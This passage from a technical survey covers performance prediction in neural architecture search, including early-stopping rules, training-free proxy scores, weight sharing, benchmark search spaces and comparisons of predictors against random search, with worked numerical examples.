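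*Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler rule with no maximum budget. The user sets the minimum expected improvement in score that justifies another training step, and the search ends when no run's expected improvement from one more step exceeds that minimum. Suppose the best score so far is 0.900, and the most promising run is forecast to score 0.899 after its next epoch, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Its expected improvement is about 0.0004, so the search ends if the minimum per epoch is 0.001 and continues if it is 0.0002.

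A rule that looks only one step ahead can end a search too soon. If the best score so far is 0.900, a run might be certain to score 0.899 after the next epoch and 0.908 after the one following. Training for both epochs would gain 0.008 for a penalty of 0.002, but the rule stops because the first epoch alone gains nothing. Vu and colleagues add a check that looks two steps ahead before stopping. They tested it on recorded curves from three collections, using seven penalty sizes for each. The check clearly helped in two of the 21 combinations, both with small penalties, and clearly hurt in three, all on LCBench. The one-step rule is a reasonable default unless the penalty for training is very small relative to the value of a better score.

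They also compared the simple rule with ifBO running to a budget of 300 steps. With the cost set to 0.001 on LCBench, the rule stopped after 47 epochs on average and scored 0.018 lower. Stopping early is therefore better if each epoch saved is worth more than about 0.00007 in score. The rule also had higher utility than Lee's method in all 21 combinations, but the comparison used a version of Lee's method without the training on past runs.

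### Choosing between the methods

The choice depends mainly on whether runs can resume and whether finished runs of similar models are available.

| Can runs resume? | Related past runs? | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | A fixed short training for every configuration, then full training for the best few |
| No | Yes | A regressor trained on the past runs, with δ = 0.01 |
| Yes | No | ASHA with many machines, freeze-thaw with few |
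| Yes | Yes | Freeze-thaw with a forecaster trained on the past runs |

ASHA works well on parallel machines because each decision uses only scores that are already available. Freeze-thaw methods can also run in parallel, but each new choice must account for results that are still pending. Fredsgaard and colleagues mention a remedy from Bayesian optimisation called Constant Liar, which temporarily assigns the same made-up score to every pending evaluation. Freeze-thaw methods must also store checkpoints of all paused runs, which can be a serious burden for large models.

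If every run follows a schedule that delays most of the improvement, no run should be stopped until after the delayed rise in scores, or the forecaster should be trained on runs with the same schedule. If neither is possible, it is safer to train fewer configurations to completion than to stop many because of misleading early scores.

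## Scoring networks before any training

Every method so far needs some training, either of the candidate or of other networks. A training-free score, also called a zero-cost proxy, is instead computed from a network with random starting weights, usually on one batch of data. A higher score should mean better accuracy after training. In *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) measured an average of 2.6 seconds per score without a graphics card, or about 43 minutes for 1,000 candidates.

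Random weights contain no information about the task, but the architecture already determines how signals move through the network. If the gradient shrinks as it travels back from the output, the early layers will learn slowly. If the network responds to very different images in almost the same way, training will have to separate those responses. Both properties are measurable before training.

Such a measurement can only predict accuracy if it depends more on the architecture than on the random weights. The measured property must also still matter at the end of training, and it must vary enough between candidates to outweigh other differences, such as size. The first condition mostly holds. In *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS*, Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) scored all 15,625 networks in NAS-Bench-201 with five seeds, and each score's correlation with final accuracy changed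 by less than 0.01. The evidence on the other two conditions is mixed.

A score computed before the first training step can't depend on the learning rate or the number of epochs, so it can only compare architectures that will train with the same settings.

### Scores from weights and gradients

Several scores come from pruning, which removes a network's least important weights. Pruning methods calculate how important each weight is, and Abdelfattah and colleagues add up these values to score the whole network.

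| Score | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Sum over layers of ‖∂L/∂θ‖ | One labelled batch |
| SNIP | Sum over weights of \|θ · ∂L/∂θ\| | One labelled batch |
| SynFlow | Sum over weights of θ · ∂R/∂θ | None |

L is the loss on the batch and θ is the weights. The gradient norm sums the lengths of the layers' gradients, so a layer with two weights and gradients of 3 and 4 contributes 5. SNIP estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.4 with a gradient of −0.5 contributes 0.2.

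SynFlow replaces the loss with a quantity R that needs no data. It makes all the weights positive, sets every input to 1 and adds up the outputs. In a simple network, R is the sum over all paths from input to output of the product of the weights along each path. The score is the sum of one term per weight, and each term adds up the products of the paths through that weight. Suppose one input feeds two hidden units through weights of 1 and 2, and these feed one output through weights of 3 and 1. The path products are 3 and 2, so R is 5. The four terms are 3, 2, 3 and 2, so the score is 10. A third hidden unit with weights of 1 and 1 would raise the score to 12. Every extra path raises the score, so it partly reflects how many weights the network has.

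### Scores that compare inputs

Mellor, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Architecture Search without Training*, instead measure how differently an untrained network responds to different inputs. They published two versions of their score. The first uses the Jacobian, which describes how the network's output would change with each input value. It calculates the Jacobian for each of the N images in a batch, then the correlations between the Jacobians. Serianni and Kalita (2023), in *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers*, give the formula that turns such a correlation matrix into a score:

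S = −Σ [log(λₙ + k) + 1/(λₙ + k)]

The λₙ are the N eigenvalues of the matrix, and k is set to 0.00001 to prevent division by zero. For two images with correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r. Uncorrelated images give the maximum score, −2, and a correlation of 0.9 gives about −8.9.

The second version uses rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For each image, it records a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Two images with the same code pass through exactly the same linear function, and Mellor and colleagues argue that this makes them harder to separate during training. The score is the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix K, with entries

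K(i, j) = number of units − number of positions where codes i and j differ

Suppose two networks, each with four units, are scored on the same two images. If the first network gives the images the codes 1100 and 0011, the codes differ in all four positions, so K is [[4, 0], [0, 4]] and its determinant is 16. If the second gives them 1100 and 1101, the codes differ in one position, so K is [[4, 3], [3, 4]] and its determinant is 16 − 9 = 7. The scores are log 16 = 2.77 and log 7 = 1.95, so the first network ranks higher. Identical codes would give a determinant of 0 and a score of minus infinity.

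Papers usually call the first version jacob_cov or jacov, and the second NASWOT, nwot or relu_logdet. The two versions can give very different results on the same networks, so it helps to check which one a paper used.

### The parameter-count baseline

Larger networks are often more accurate, so an obvious baseline is to rank candidates by parameter count or FLOPs. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, Abdelfattah and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between each score and final accuracy. It was 0.74 for SynFlow, 0.73 for the Jacobian score, and 0.58 for both SNIP and the gradient norm. A majority vote among SynFlow, SNIP and the Jacobian score reached 0.82. Training reduced versions of the networks for a few epochs gave a correlation of 0.61 with settings recommended in earlier work and 0.80 with better settings.

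They did not report a result for the parameter count. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, later measured 0.75 for it on the same networks. SynFlow and the Jacobian score were therefore no better than the parameter count, and SNIP and the gradient norm were clearly worse.

Broader tests gave similar results. Krishnakumar and colleagues compared 13 scores, including the two counts, on 28 combinations of search space and task. Mellor's second version and FLOPs had the highest correlations overall. SNIP did well on NAS-Bench-201 but did worse than both counts on average elsewhere. *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2020) tested eight scores on NAS-Bench-201 and NAS-Bench-301, and only Mellor's second version ranked networks better than the parameter count.

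Newer scores do better. ZiCo measures how much gradients vary relative to their size, and AZ-NAS combines four measurements of the untrained network. Yang and colleagues compared many scores on four collections of image networks. In one of these, NATS-SSS, all the networks have the same connections and differ only in layer width. The table gives some of the Spearman correlations, including those for both stages of their own method, CoRA-NAS.

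| Method | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | NATS-SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| FLOPs | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Gradient norm | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| SNIP | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| SynFlow | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Mellor, second version | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| ZiCo | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
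| CoRA-NAS, no training | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CoRA-NAS, some training | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that no single score robustly beats the parameter count both when networks differ in structure and when they differ in size. In their results, however, ZiCo beats the parameter count on all four collections, although its lead on NATS-SSS is under 0.02.

A score can also correlate well with accuracy overall but be poor at identifying the best networks. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, Abdelfattah and colleagues took the 64 networks that each score ranked highest and counted how many were among the most accurate 5%. Random selection would give about three. SynFlow's list had 44, while those of SNIP and the gradient norm had none, despite their correlations of 0.58. On NAS-Bench-101, SynFlow's list had only 12. Yang and colleagues drew random samples of 3,000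 networks from NAS-Bench-201 and picked the top-ranked network in each. Picking by parameter count gave an average CIFAR-10 accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 92.1% for Mellor's second version.

### Biases towards certain shapes

Ning and colleagues explain some of these failures by looking at the networks that each score ranked highest. On NAS-Bench-201, SNIP and the gradient norm favoured networks without skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. Those networks are far from the best, but their gradients can grow enormous from layer to layer, which inflates any score that adds up gradients. SynFlow favoured very large networks. Both of Mellor's versions favoured networks that are shallow or use small convolutions, in which each unit responds to only a small part of the image.

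The same score can have different biases in different search spaces. Krishnakumar and colleagues found that Mellor's second version had a correlation of 0.95 with parameter count on NAS-Bench-301, so it mostly reflects network size there. Its correlation with the share of convolutions relative to pooling was 0.78 on NAS-Bench-301 but only 0.06 on NAS-Bench-201.

One attempted correction divides a score f by b + C, where b measures the biased property, such as the number of operations, and C is an adjustable constant. For SynFlow on NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-100, reducing the score's correlation with size from 0.57 to 0.35 raised its correlation with accuracy from 0.68 to 0.71. Removing the size bias completely lowered the correlation with accuracy to 0.64, because larger networks in this collection are more accurate. Removing the convolution bias from Mellor's second version on NAS-Bench-301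 lowered its correlation with accuracy from 0.49 to 0.03. The best correction depends on how strongly the property affects accuracy, and finding that out usually requires training some networks.

### Changing the data or the labels

SynFlow and the parameter count use no data, so they give the same ranking for every dataset with the same input size and number of classes. Mellor's scores use images but no labels. If someone labels the same photographs first by whether they show an animal and then by whether they were taken outdoors, each network gets the same score for both tasks, even if the best architecture for one is a poor choice for the other. Shuffling the labels at random would also leave the scores unchanged, although no network could then do better than chance on new images.

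SNIP and the gradient norm use labels through the loss. But Ning and colleagues found that most scores ranked networks similarly when random noise replaced the images, so even scores that use data depend little on its content.

*A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) tests how well the scores transfer, using 1,000 NAS-Bench-201 architectures on three datasets: CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 projected onto a sphere and randomly rotated, and random-noise images labelled by ten random networks.

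| Spearman correlation | CIFAR-100 | Spherical CIFAR-100 | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynFlow | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Jacobian score | 0.72 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gradient norm | 0.68 | 0.01 | −0.31 |
| Parameter count | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The spherical version keeps the original labels, so changing the images alone made most of the scores useless. In the synthetic data, both the images and the labels differ, so its results don't isolate the effect of labelling. The parameter count also failed on both. On unfamiliar data, it is safer to train a few dozen candidates and check that a score ranks them correctly before using it on thousands.

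### Recurrent networks and transformers

Serianni and Kalita tested the scores on 8,795 recurrent networks from NAS-Bench-NLP, trained to predict the next word. No existing score had a Kendall's tau above 0.28. Their own score, hidden covariance, had a tau of 0.37. It applies the eigenvalue formula to the states passed between the network's layers. Parameter count did not correlate with performance, so a training-free score was the better choice here.

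Serianni and Kalita trained 500 small variants of BERT, a transformer, with two or four layers, and tested them on a set of language-understanding tasks. Parameter count had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.44 with the models' performance. The best training-free score, attention confidence, measures how strongly each part of the attention mechanism concentrates on a single token. Its tau was 0.49 when summed over the network but only about 0.3 after correcting for the number of parts, so much of the higher figure came from size. Serianni and Kalita suggest that size dominates because transformer search spaces mostly repeat the same kind of block. They did not test decoder-only models, the design behind most text generators.

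Researchers have since tried to find better formulas automatically, as LPZero (2024) does for language models. More recent papers on training-free methods include *InTrain* (2026) and *ZAPS* (2026).

### Correcting the ranking with a few epochs

Recalculating a score after some training doesn't generally improve it. In the ICLR Blog Track experiments on CIFAR-10, the Jacobian score's correlation fell from 0.69 before training to −0.02 after one epoch. CoRA-NAS therefore combines training-free scores with early validation accuracy.

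The method's first stage uses the parameter count, SynFlow, one of Mellor's scores and two of the measurements from AZ-NAS. It converts each into a percentile rank, from near 0 for the worst network to 1 for the best. It then drops any measure whose correlation with the average rank of the others is below −0.3, and adds up the logarithms of the remaining ranks. Using logarithms penalises networks that rank very low on any one measure. For example, the logarithms of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to −1.39, while those of 0.9 and 0.1 add up to −2.41.

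The second stage has four steps:

1. Select about 6.4% of the candidates, spread evenly over the first ranking, and train them for about 15% of the normal epochs.
2. Extrapolate their validation curves with two simple formulas and rank them by the forecasts. The correction for each is its new percentile minus its old one.
3. Train an ensemble of decision trees to predict the correction from the architecture and the training-free scores, and apply it to every candidate at half strength.
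4. Average each result with those of architectures that differ in one operation, giving these neighbours a weight of 30%.

For example, a candidate at 0.60 with a predicted correction of 0.20 moves to 0.70. If its neighbours average 0.60, its final value is 0.67.

The correction helped most on NATS-SSS, where the first stage had done worse than the parameter count. Yang and colleagues estimate that it takes about 1% of the computation needed to train every candidate. On NAS-Bench-201, this means training 1,000 networks for 30 epochs each, which takes as much computation as fully training 150 networks. The correction raised the correlation there only from 0.93 to 0.95, so the first stage alone may be enough.

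Fitting a predictor to the results of fully trained networks can also improve on single scores. Krishnakumar and colleagues used 100 trained networks from NAS-Bench-201 to fit boosted trees that predict CIFAR-100 accuracy. The correlation was 0.64 with only the architecture as input and 0.91 with all 13 scores, whether or not the architecture was included. On the same dataset, the first stage of CoRA-NAS reached 0.93 without any training, although the two studies used different test sets.

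The corrected ranking can still put a poor network first. On NATS-SSS with CIFAR-100, one misleading early curve caused a network with 67.6% accuracy to rank first, although a shortlist from the uncorrected ranking contained one with 70.7%. Yang and colleagues recommend training a shortlist briefly before choosing. They also used each of several methods to pick one network from 100,000 candidates in a much larger search space, then trained each pick with five seeds. On CIFAR-10, the corrected ranking's pick had an error of 2.81%, compared with 3.11% for AZ-NAS, 3.04% for the first stage alone and 3.09% for a random pick. Because they tested only one network per method, luck could account for part of the difference.

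On the recurrent networks in NAS-Bench-NLP, the first stage had a correlation of only 0.27, and the correction did not reliably improve it. The validation loss after eight epochs had a correlation of about 0.92 by itself. For networks like these, training every candidate for eight epochs is a much better way to rank them, if there is enough compute.

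## Using predictions in architecture search

An architecture search uses a predictor to decide which networks to train, then uses the results to improve the predictor. Most searches repeat the same loop:

1. Train a small starting set of networks, usually drawn at random.
2. Fit a predictor to their scores.
3. Propose new candidates and predict their scores.
4. Train the most promising few.
5. Add their real scores to the data, refit the predictor and return to step 3, until the budget runs out.

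The search returns the trained network with the best validation score. A wrong prediction can waste a training run or make the search skip a good network, but it can't by itself make the search return a bad one.

Other kinds of predictor fit into the same loop. A training-free score can replace the fitted predictor in the first rounds, when there are few results to learn from, and a learning-curve forecast can shorten the training in step 4.

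### Evolution and Bayesian optimisation

Evolutionary searches propose candidates by making small random changes, called mutations, to networks that have done well. Regularised evolution, a common version that doesn't use a predictor, picks a random group from the current population, mutates the best member of that group and trains the new network. It then removes the oldest network in the population, so even one that scored well by luck is eventually dropped.

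Predictor-guided evolution creates many mutants and trains only the ones predicted to perform best. In the version White and colleagues tested, each round mutates the five best networks 40 times apiece, which gives 200 candidates. A predictor fitted to every network trained so far scores the candidates, and the search trains the top 20. Over 25 rounds, it makes 5,000 predictions and trains 500 networks.

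Bayesian optimisation also uses the uncertainty of each prediction. White's version draws 200 random candidates per round and scores them with three copies of the predictor, which differ in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Greater disagreement among the copies indicates a more uncertain prediction. An acquisition function then combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a priority for each candidate.

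Suppose the best accuracy so far is 94.0. Candidate A's predicted accuracy is 94.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For candidate B, the three copies predict 93.2, 93.8 and 94.4, with a mean of 93.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A search that used only the means would train A first. But the expected improvement is 0.04 points for A and 0.15 for B, because B has a reasonable chance of being much better. White and colleagues used a different acquisition function, Thompson sampling, which draws a random score from each candidate's distribution and trains the candidates with the highest draws. Thompson sampling would rank B above A about 37% of the time.

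*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using uncertainty helps in a search over whole training programs. A language model proposes changes to a program that trains a small language model for five minutes, and a Gaussian process chooses which version to run. Choosing by the mean prediction alone worked well at first but levelled off at a worse result than choosing by either of two acquisition functions that include uncertainty.

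### The benchmark search spaces

Most comparisons of search methods use public collections of trained networks. A program looks up each network's score instead of training the network, so researchers can repeat a search hundreds of times. In the four collections that White and colleagues used, the networks differ only in the design of a small unit called a cell.

| Search space | Possible architectures | What varies | Trained networks |
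|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | About 423,000 | Up to five operations of three kinds, with up to nine connections | All, on CIFAR-10 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 15,625 | One of five operations on each of six fixed connections | All, on three image datasets |
| DARTS | About 10¹⁸ | Two cells, with one of eight operations on each connection | 23,000, on CIFAR-10 |
| NAS-Bench-NLP | About 10⁵³ | Recurrent cells with up to 25 nodes and seven kinds of operation | 14,000, on Penn Treebank text |

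NAS-Bench-201 has complete 200-epoch training curves, whereas NAS-Bench-101 has accuracies at only four points in training, too few for most curve forecasters. Only 6,466 of the 15,625 networks in NAS-Bench-201 are distinct, because many cells are the same graph written differently. A random split can therefore put copies of one network in both the training and test sets.

The DARTS space is too large for a table to cover every network. NAS-Bench-301 instead predicts scores with a regression model fitted to trained networks, and uses those predictions as the true scores. A search on this benchmark can therefore succeed by finding networks whose scores the regression model overestimates.

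### Weight sharing

Weight sharing avoids training every candidate separately. It builds one large network, the supernet, that contains every operation in the search space, so each candidate is a part of it. Pourchot, Ducarouge and Sigaud (2020), in *To Share or Not To Share*, tested a standard procedure:

1. For each batch of training data, pick a random candidate and update only the weights it uses.
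2. After training, switch on one candidate at a time and measure its validation accuracy with the shared weights.
3. Train the highest-scoring candidates from scratch.

Differentiable search, the method the DARTS space is named after, gives every operation an adjustable strength and uses gradient descent to learn these strengths along with the network's weights.

The rankings are disputed because many candidate networks share the same weights, and an update that helps one can harm another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ranking Correlation of Supernet with Candidates Enhancement and Progressive Training*, won a competition on supernet rankings partly by reducing weight sharing. *FairNAS* (2019) attributes biased scores to uneven training of the operations and evens out their updates. *How Does Supernet Help in Neural Architecture Search?* (2020) concludes that weight sharing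 favours certain architectures and can distinguish better ones from worse only to a limited extent.

A supernet's predictions also depend on how researchers evaluate the candidates. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages recorded during training. In a supernet, these averages mix signals from many candidates. When Pourchot and colleagues recalculated the averages for each candidate from four batches of data, the Spearman correlation between predicted and real accuracy on NAS-Bench-101 rose from 0.24 to 0.56. They suspect that earlier studies with poor correlations skipped this step.

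Even with that correction, a good correlation did not guarantee a good search. Pourchot and colleagues ranked 10,000 random candidates with a supernet, trained the top one, and compared it with the result of a random search that took the same total time. In one subset of NAS-Bench-101, the correlation was 0.64, but the average regret was 0.68 points higher than for random search because the supernet ranked a group of mostly poor networks, with a 3×3 convolution at the first node, too high. In another subset, the correlation was similar (0.68), but the regret was 1.37 points lower than for random search because the supernet highly ranked networks with a direct connection from input to output, which are better on average.

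White and colleagues also found low values of Kendall's tau for shared weights, but they note that searches based on weight sharing can still find strong networks. The results from Pourchot's two subsets help explain how these searches can succeed despite the low correlation.

### Thirty-one predictors compared

White and colleagues tested each of 31 predictors with 154 combinations of 11 set-up budgets and 14 query budgets. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, the set-up budget ranged from one second to about 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to train 1,000 networks. The query budget ranged from one second to five hours, almost long enough for a full training run. For each combination, they measured Kendall's tau on 200 random architectures and averaged it over 100 trials.

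Only seven predictors had the highest tau at any of the 154 budgets on NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10. When both budgets were small, the best were SynFlow and the Jacobian score, which each take about three seconds per network. On NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201, both beat every learned predictor that had 30 hours of set-up. But 30 hours is enough to train only about six networks on NAS-Bench-201, so the learned predictors had very little training data. As in other tests on NAS-Bench-201, the parameter count did about as well as either score. None of the six training-free scores did well on the DARTS space.

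When predictors had no set-up time but a long time for each query, the best one was usually TSE-E, the training loss over the latest epoch. But on NAS-Bench-NLP, the current validation accuracy was better.

Performance was closest for large set-up budgets and short queries, where 16 learned predictors could be used. Graph networks and SemiNAS did best with the smaller set-up budgets in this range. SemiNAS supplements a small set of results with untrained architectures, which it labels with its own predictions and adds to its training data. Boosted trees did best with more results, reaching a tau of 0.73 on NAS-Bench-201 with a set-up budget equivalent to about 56 trained networks. BANANAS did best on NAS-Bench-101, but simpler models outperformed it when they used the same path encoding.

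Predictors that combine past runs with the start of the new learning curve did well when both budgets were substantial. White and colleagues compared two of these on NAS-Bench-201, giving them about ten epochs of each new run. With the equivalent of four finished networks to learn from, an extension of Domhan's curve fitting that uses earlier curves had a tau of 0.80, while Baker's regressor had 0.74. With about 60 networks, Baker's regressor was slightly ahead, at 0.82 to 0.80.

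### Combining different kinds of evidence

OMNI, the combined predictor of White and colleagues, feeds the architecture encoding, the Jacobian score and TSE-E into a boosted-tree model. It was strong at almost every budget, and its tau was up to 30% higher than the next-best predictor's, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.65. Versions with only two of the three inputs gained at most about 20%, so each input adds information the others lack.

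Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture-Aware Learning Curve Extrapolation via Graph Ordinary Differential Equation*, also use both the architecture and the early learning curve. One network summarises the first epochs as a starting state, and a graph network summarises the architecture. A learned differential equation then updates the state over time, at a rate that depends partly on the architecture summary. They report that ranking models after as few as ten epochs makes selection 20 times faster than training every model fully.

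Predicting performance on a random test set is easier than in many searches, because evolutionary search mostly compares closely related networks. White and colleagues therefore ran a second test on NAS-Bench-201. They took the best five of 50 random networks and made 200 test networks from them, each with up to three features changed. The learned predictors became much less accurate, even though they had trained on networks mutated in a similar way, while training-free scores and curve-based predictors did about as well as before. OMNI's advantage also shrank.

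The learned predictors were still useful in complete searches. SemiNAS and a related predictor, NAO, found the best networks in short searches, and boosted trees did best in long ones. Adding the Jacobian score to boosted trees consistently improved the search. White and colleagues did not include random search, so their results show which predictors work best but not how much time any of them saves.

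### Choosing a predictor by budget

The table turns these results into starting points. The boundary of about 50 networks comes from NAS-Bench-201 and will differ elsewhere.

| Trained networks | Time available per candidate | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Seconds | SynFlow or the Jacobian score, alongside the parameter count |
| None | Part of a training run | TSE-E |
| Fewer than about 50 | Seconds | A graph network or SemiNAS, with training-free scores as extra inputs |
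| About 50 or more | Seconds | Boosted trees, with training-free scores as extra inputs |
| About 50 or more | Part of a training run | Boosted trees that also use TSE-E |

In a large search space like DARTS, training some networks first is better than relying on a training-free score alone. If the search will mostly compare close variants, part of the budget should go to short training runs.

A team might have 1,000 candidate architectures that each take 2 GPU-hours to train, or 2,000 GPU-hours in total. Training 100 random candidates to fit a predictor takes 200 GPU-hours, and calculating a training-free score for all 1,000, at three seconds each, takes another 0.8. Training the 20 candidates with the best predictions takes 40 more. The total is about 241 GPU-hours, 88% less than training every candidate.

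Random search could train 120 candidates in the same time, and the best of those would rank about eighth out of 1,000 on average. The predictor is worth using only if it beats that result. Using it risks little, because the best of the 100 networks in its training set would already rank about tenth on average.

### Poor ranking among the best candidates

A search needs to rank the best candidates correctly, which a good tau doesn't guarantee. *LLMForge* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer trained to predict the performance of small language models from 1,642 architectures. It had a tau of 0.58 on 411 others, but a shortlist had to include its top 97 predictions, on average, to contain all of the best 1% (about four networks). In the example above, the same proportion would be about 240 candidates instead of 20, raising the total to about 680 GPU-hours. This is a strict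 test, because a search can succeed with just one of the best networks, but it suggests that a shortlist of 20 could easily be too short.

A higher tau doesn't always give a better shortlist. On another collection of language models, Jiang and colleagues compared their predictor with a simpler neural network. The simpler network had a higher tau (0.98 against 0.97), but it needed a shortlist of 302 models to include the best 150, while their predictor needed 222. These figures varied considerably between seeds.

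One remedy is to collect more training data from the best-performing architectures. In *YOLO-NAS-Bench*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) fitted boosted trees to 1,000 trained object detectors, then ran ten rounds of evolutionary search, training 50 of the most promising detectors in each round and refitting the predictor. The sparse tau rose from 0.694 to 0.738 after the first 200 additions and to 0.752 after all 500. Adding 200 random detectors instead raised it only to 0.701. Li and colleagues don't specify whether the test set stayed the same as the collection grew, so a change in the test set could explain part of the gain.

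### Exploiting the predictor's errors

Choosing the highest prediction also favours candidates whose accuracy the predictor overestimates. Suppose the true accuracies of 1,000 candidates have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the predictor adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top prediction will be about 3.6 points above average, but that network's true accuracy will be about 0.7 points above average, with the other 2.9 points due to error. The most accurate candidate would be about 1.6 points above average. With only ten candidates, the error in the top prediction would average 1.4 points, so the overestimate grows with the number of candidates searched.

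Evolution can make the problem worse because mutants inherit their parents' features. If the predictor overrates large convolutions, networks with large convolutions survive and pass them on to their mutants. *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning* (2025) warns that an inaccurate predictor can steer the whole population towards poor networks.

Training some of the selected networks and refitting the predictor corrects these errors if done during the search. Every five generations, Jiang and colleagues train eight new networks, four with the best predictions and four with the most uncertain ones. Each network takes 1.5 to 2 hours to train on an H100 graphics card. They then retrain the predictor on these results and the original data, so that it stays accurate on the rest of the search space.

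An architecture search can also exploit real training scores if the evaluation has a bug. In *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations*, Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) built language models from basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. A language model should predict each token without seeing it, but early bugs let certain combinations of operations use later text. The evolutionary search found and exploited these combinations every time. Woehrle and colleagues now replace all the text after a given position with padding and check that the prediction at that position stays the same. If it changes, the network has been using later text.

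### Little spread and strong random search

On some benchmarks, a predictor can improve accuracy only slightly. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space. Their average accuracy was 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the best reached 97.56%. Picking the best network from that sample would therefore gain only about half a point over picking one at random. The number of cells, usually chosen by hand, affected accuracy more than the cell design did.

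*Rethink DARTS Search Space and Renovate a New Benchmark* (2023) reports that in many earlier studies, leading methods and random picks differed by less than 0.5 points on the DARTS search space. On the paper's own benchmark, which has a wider range of accuracies, the top three methods beat random picks by an average of 1.3 points.

Random sampling is a weaker baseline than random search. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) defines random sampling as drawing one architecture at random and returning it, and random search as evaluating many and keeping the best. It recommends comparing every new method with both, and notes that many papers include neither.

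Random search is a strong baseline when good networks are common. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) points out that the best of k random networks is expected to fall in the top 100/k percent, so training 100 should find one in the top 1%. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS, a leading weight-sharing method, on an image task and a text task. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) concludes that random search often matches or beats structured methods on a fixed budget. It explains this by saying that only a few settings usually matter, but that argument is strongest when random search is compared with search over a fixed grid.

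Random search does worse in large, varied spaces, where good networks are rare. It also leaves some room for improvement on NAS-Bench-101. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), random search over 2,000 networks reached an average test accuracy of 93.66%, compared with 94.18% for the best choice available. A sample that large should include a network in the top 0.05%, so part of the gap probably comes from noise in the validation scores used to pick a network.

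### Searches in 2025 and 2026

Recent searches use almost every kind of predictor covered so far. Li and colleagues used their boosted trees to guide an evolutionary search for object detectors, with measured speed as a constraint. The four detectors they selected beat official YOLO models of similar speed by 0.7 to 4.2 points of average precision when all were trained on the same tenth of the COCO image dataset. They did not report a comparison with random search.

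Jiang and colleagues searched for language models with a good trade-off between loss and hardware costs. In a simpler test with only loss and model size, they measured the results by hypervolume, the size of the region of trade-offs that the chosen models match or beat. Evolutionary search guided by their predictor scored 1.05, modestly better than the 0.97 for random candidates.

Other language-model searches train every candidate briefly instead of using a learned predictor. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) uses an evolutionary search in which each candidate trains for about two hours on 32 A100 graphics cards, or 64 GPU-hours. It ranks candidates by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and estimates their speed from a table of earlier measurements. Woehrle and colleagues trained 1,000 candidates for about a quarter of the normal number of steps, equivalent to 250 full runs.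 On a small Shakespeare dataset, the networks they found from scratch had an average perplexity of 6.11, close to the 6.14 of a GPT-2-style transformer. On a harder collection of children's stories, their perplexity was 18.36, compared with 9.00 for the transformer. Woehrle and colleagues attribute this gap to the harder task's need for larger models and longer training, and suspect that a better search method would help.

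Weight sharing and differentiable search are also still used. *DASH* (2026) applies differentiable search to models that mix different types of attention, and the search takes only minutes on a single graphics card.

Most recently, searches have begun using language models to propose candidates. In *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025), one group of language-model agents designs architectures and writes their code, while another selects designs and pretrains them. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) uses a similar loop that gives the model summaries of past results. The paper warns that such loops can exploit flaws in the evaluation, so its method checks the code for errors such as looking ahead in the text.

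Yu and colleagues tested whether a language model in this role still benefits from a separate predictor. Both versions of their search started from a program that scored 1.007 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. The search reached 0.934 when a Gaussian process chose which programs to run. The language model alone levelled off at 0.977 after about 255 runs, but it reached about 0.956 in a longer test of 875 runs. Comparing against the shorter test therefore exaggerates the benefit of the Gaussian process, though the benefit is still clear against the longer one.

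## Judging how hard a dataset is and what more data would bring

An architecture search compares networks on one dataset, usually after training some of them on it. A new dataset has no such results, so a predictor has to rely on runs from other datasets and a measure of how the new dataset compares with them. A related problem is predicting how much more data would help a model that works but isn't accurate enough.

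### Choosing an algorithm from a description of the data

In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice described the general task as the algorithm selection problem. It consists of a set of problems, a set of algorithms, a measure of how well each algorithm does on each problem, and a list of features that are quick to compute for any problem. The aim is to find a rule that uses a new problem's features to pick the algorithm that will do best on it. In machine learning the problems are datasets, and researchers call their features meta-features.

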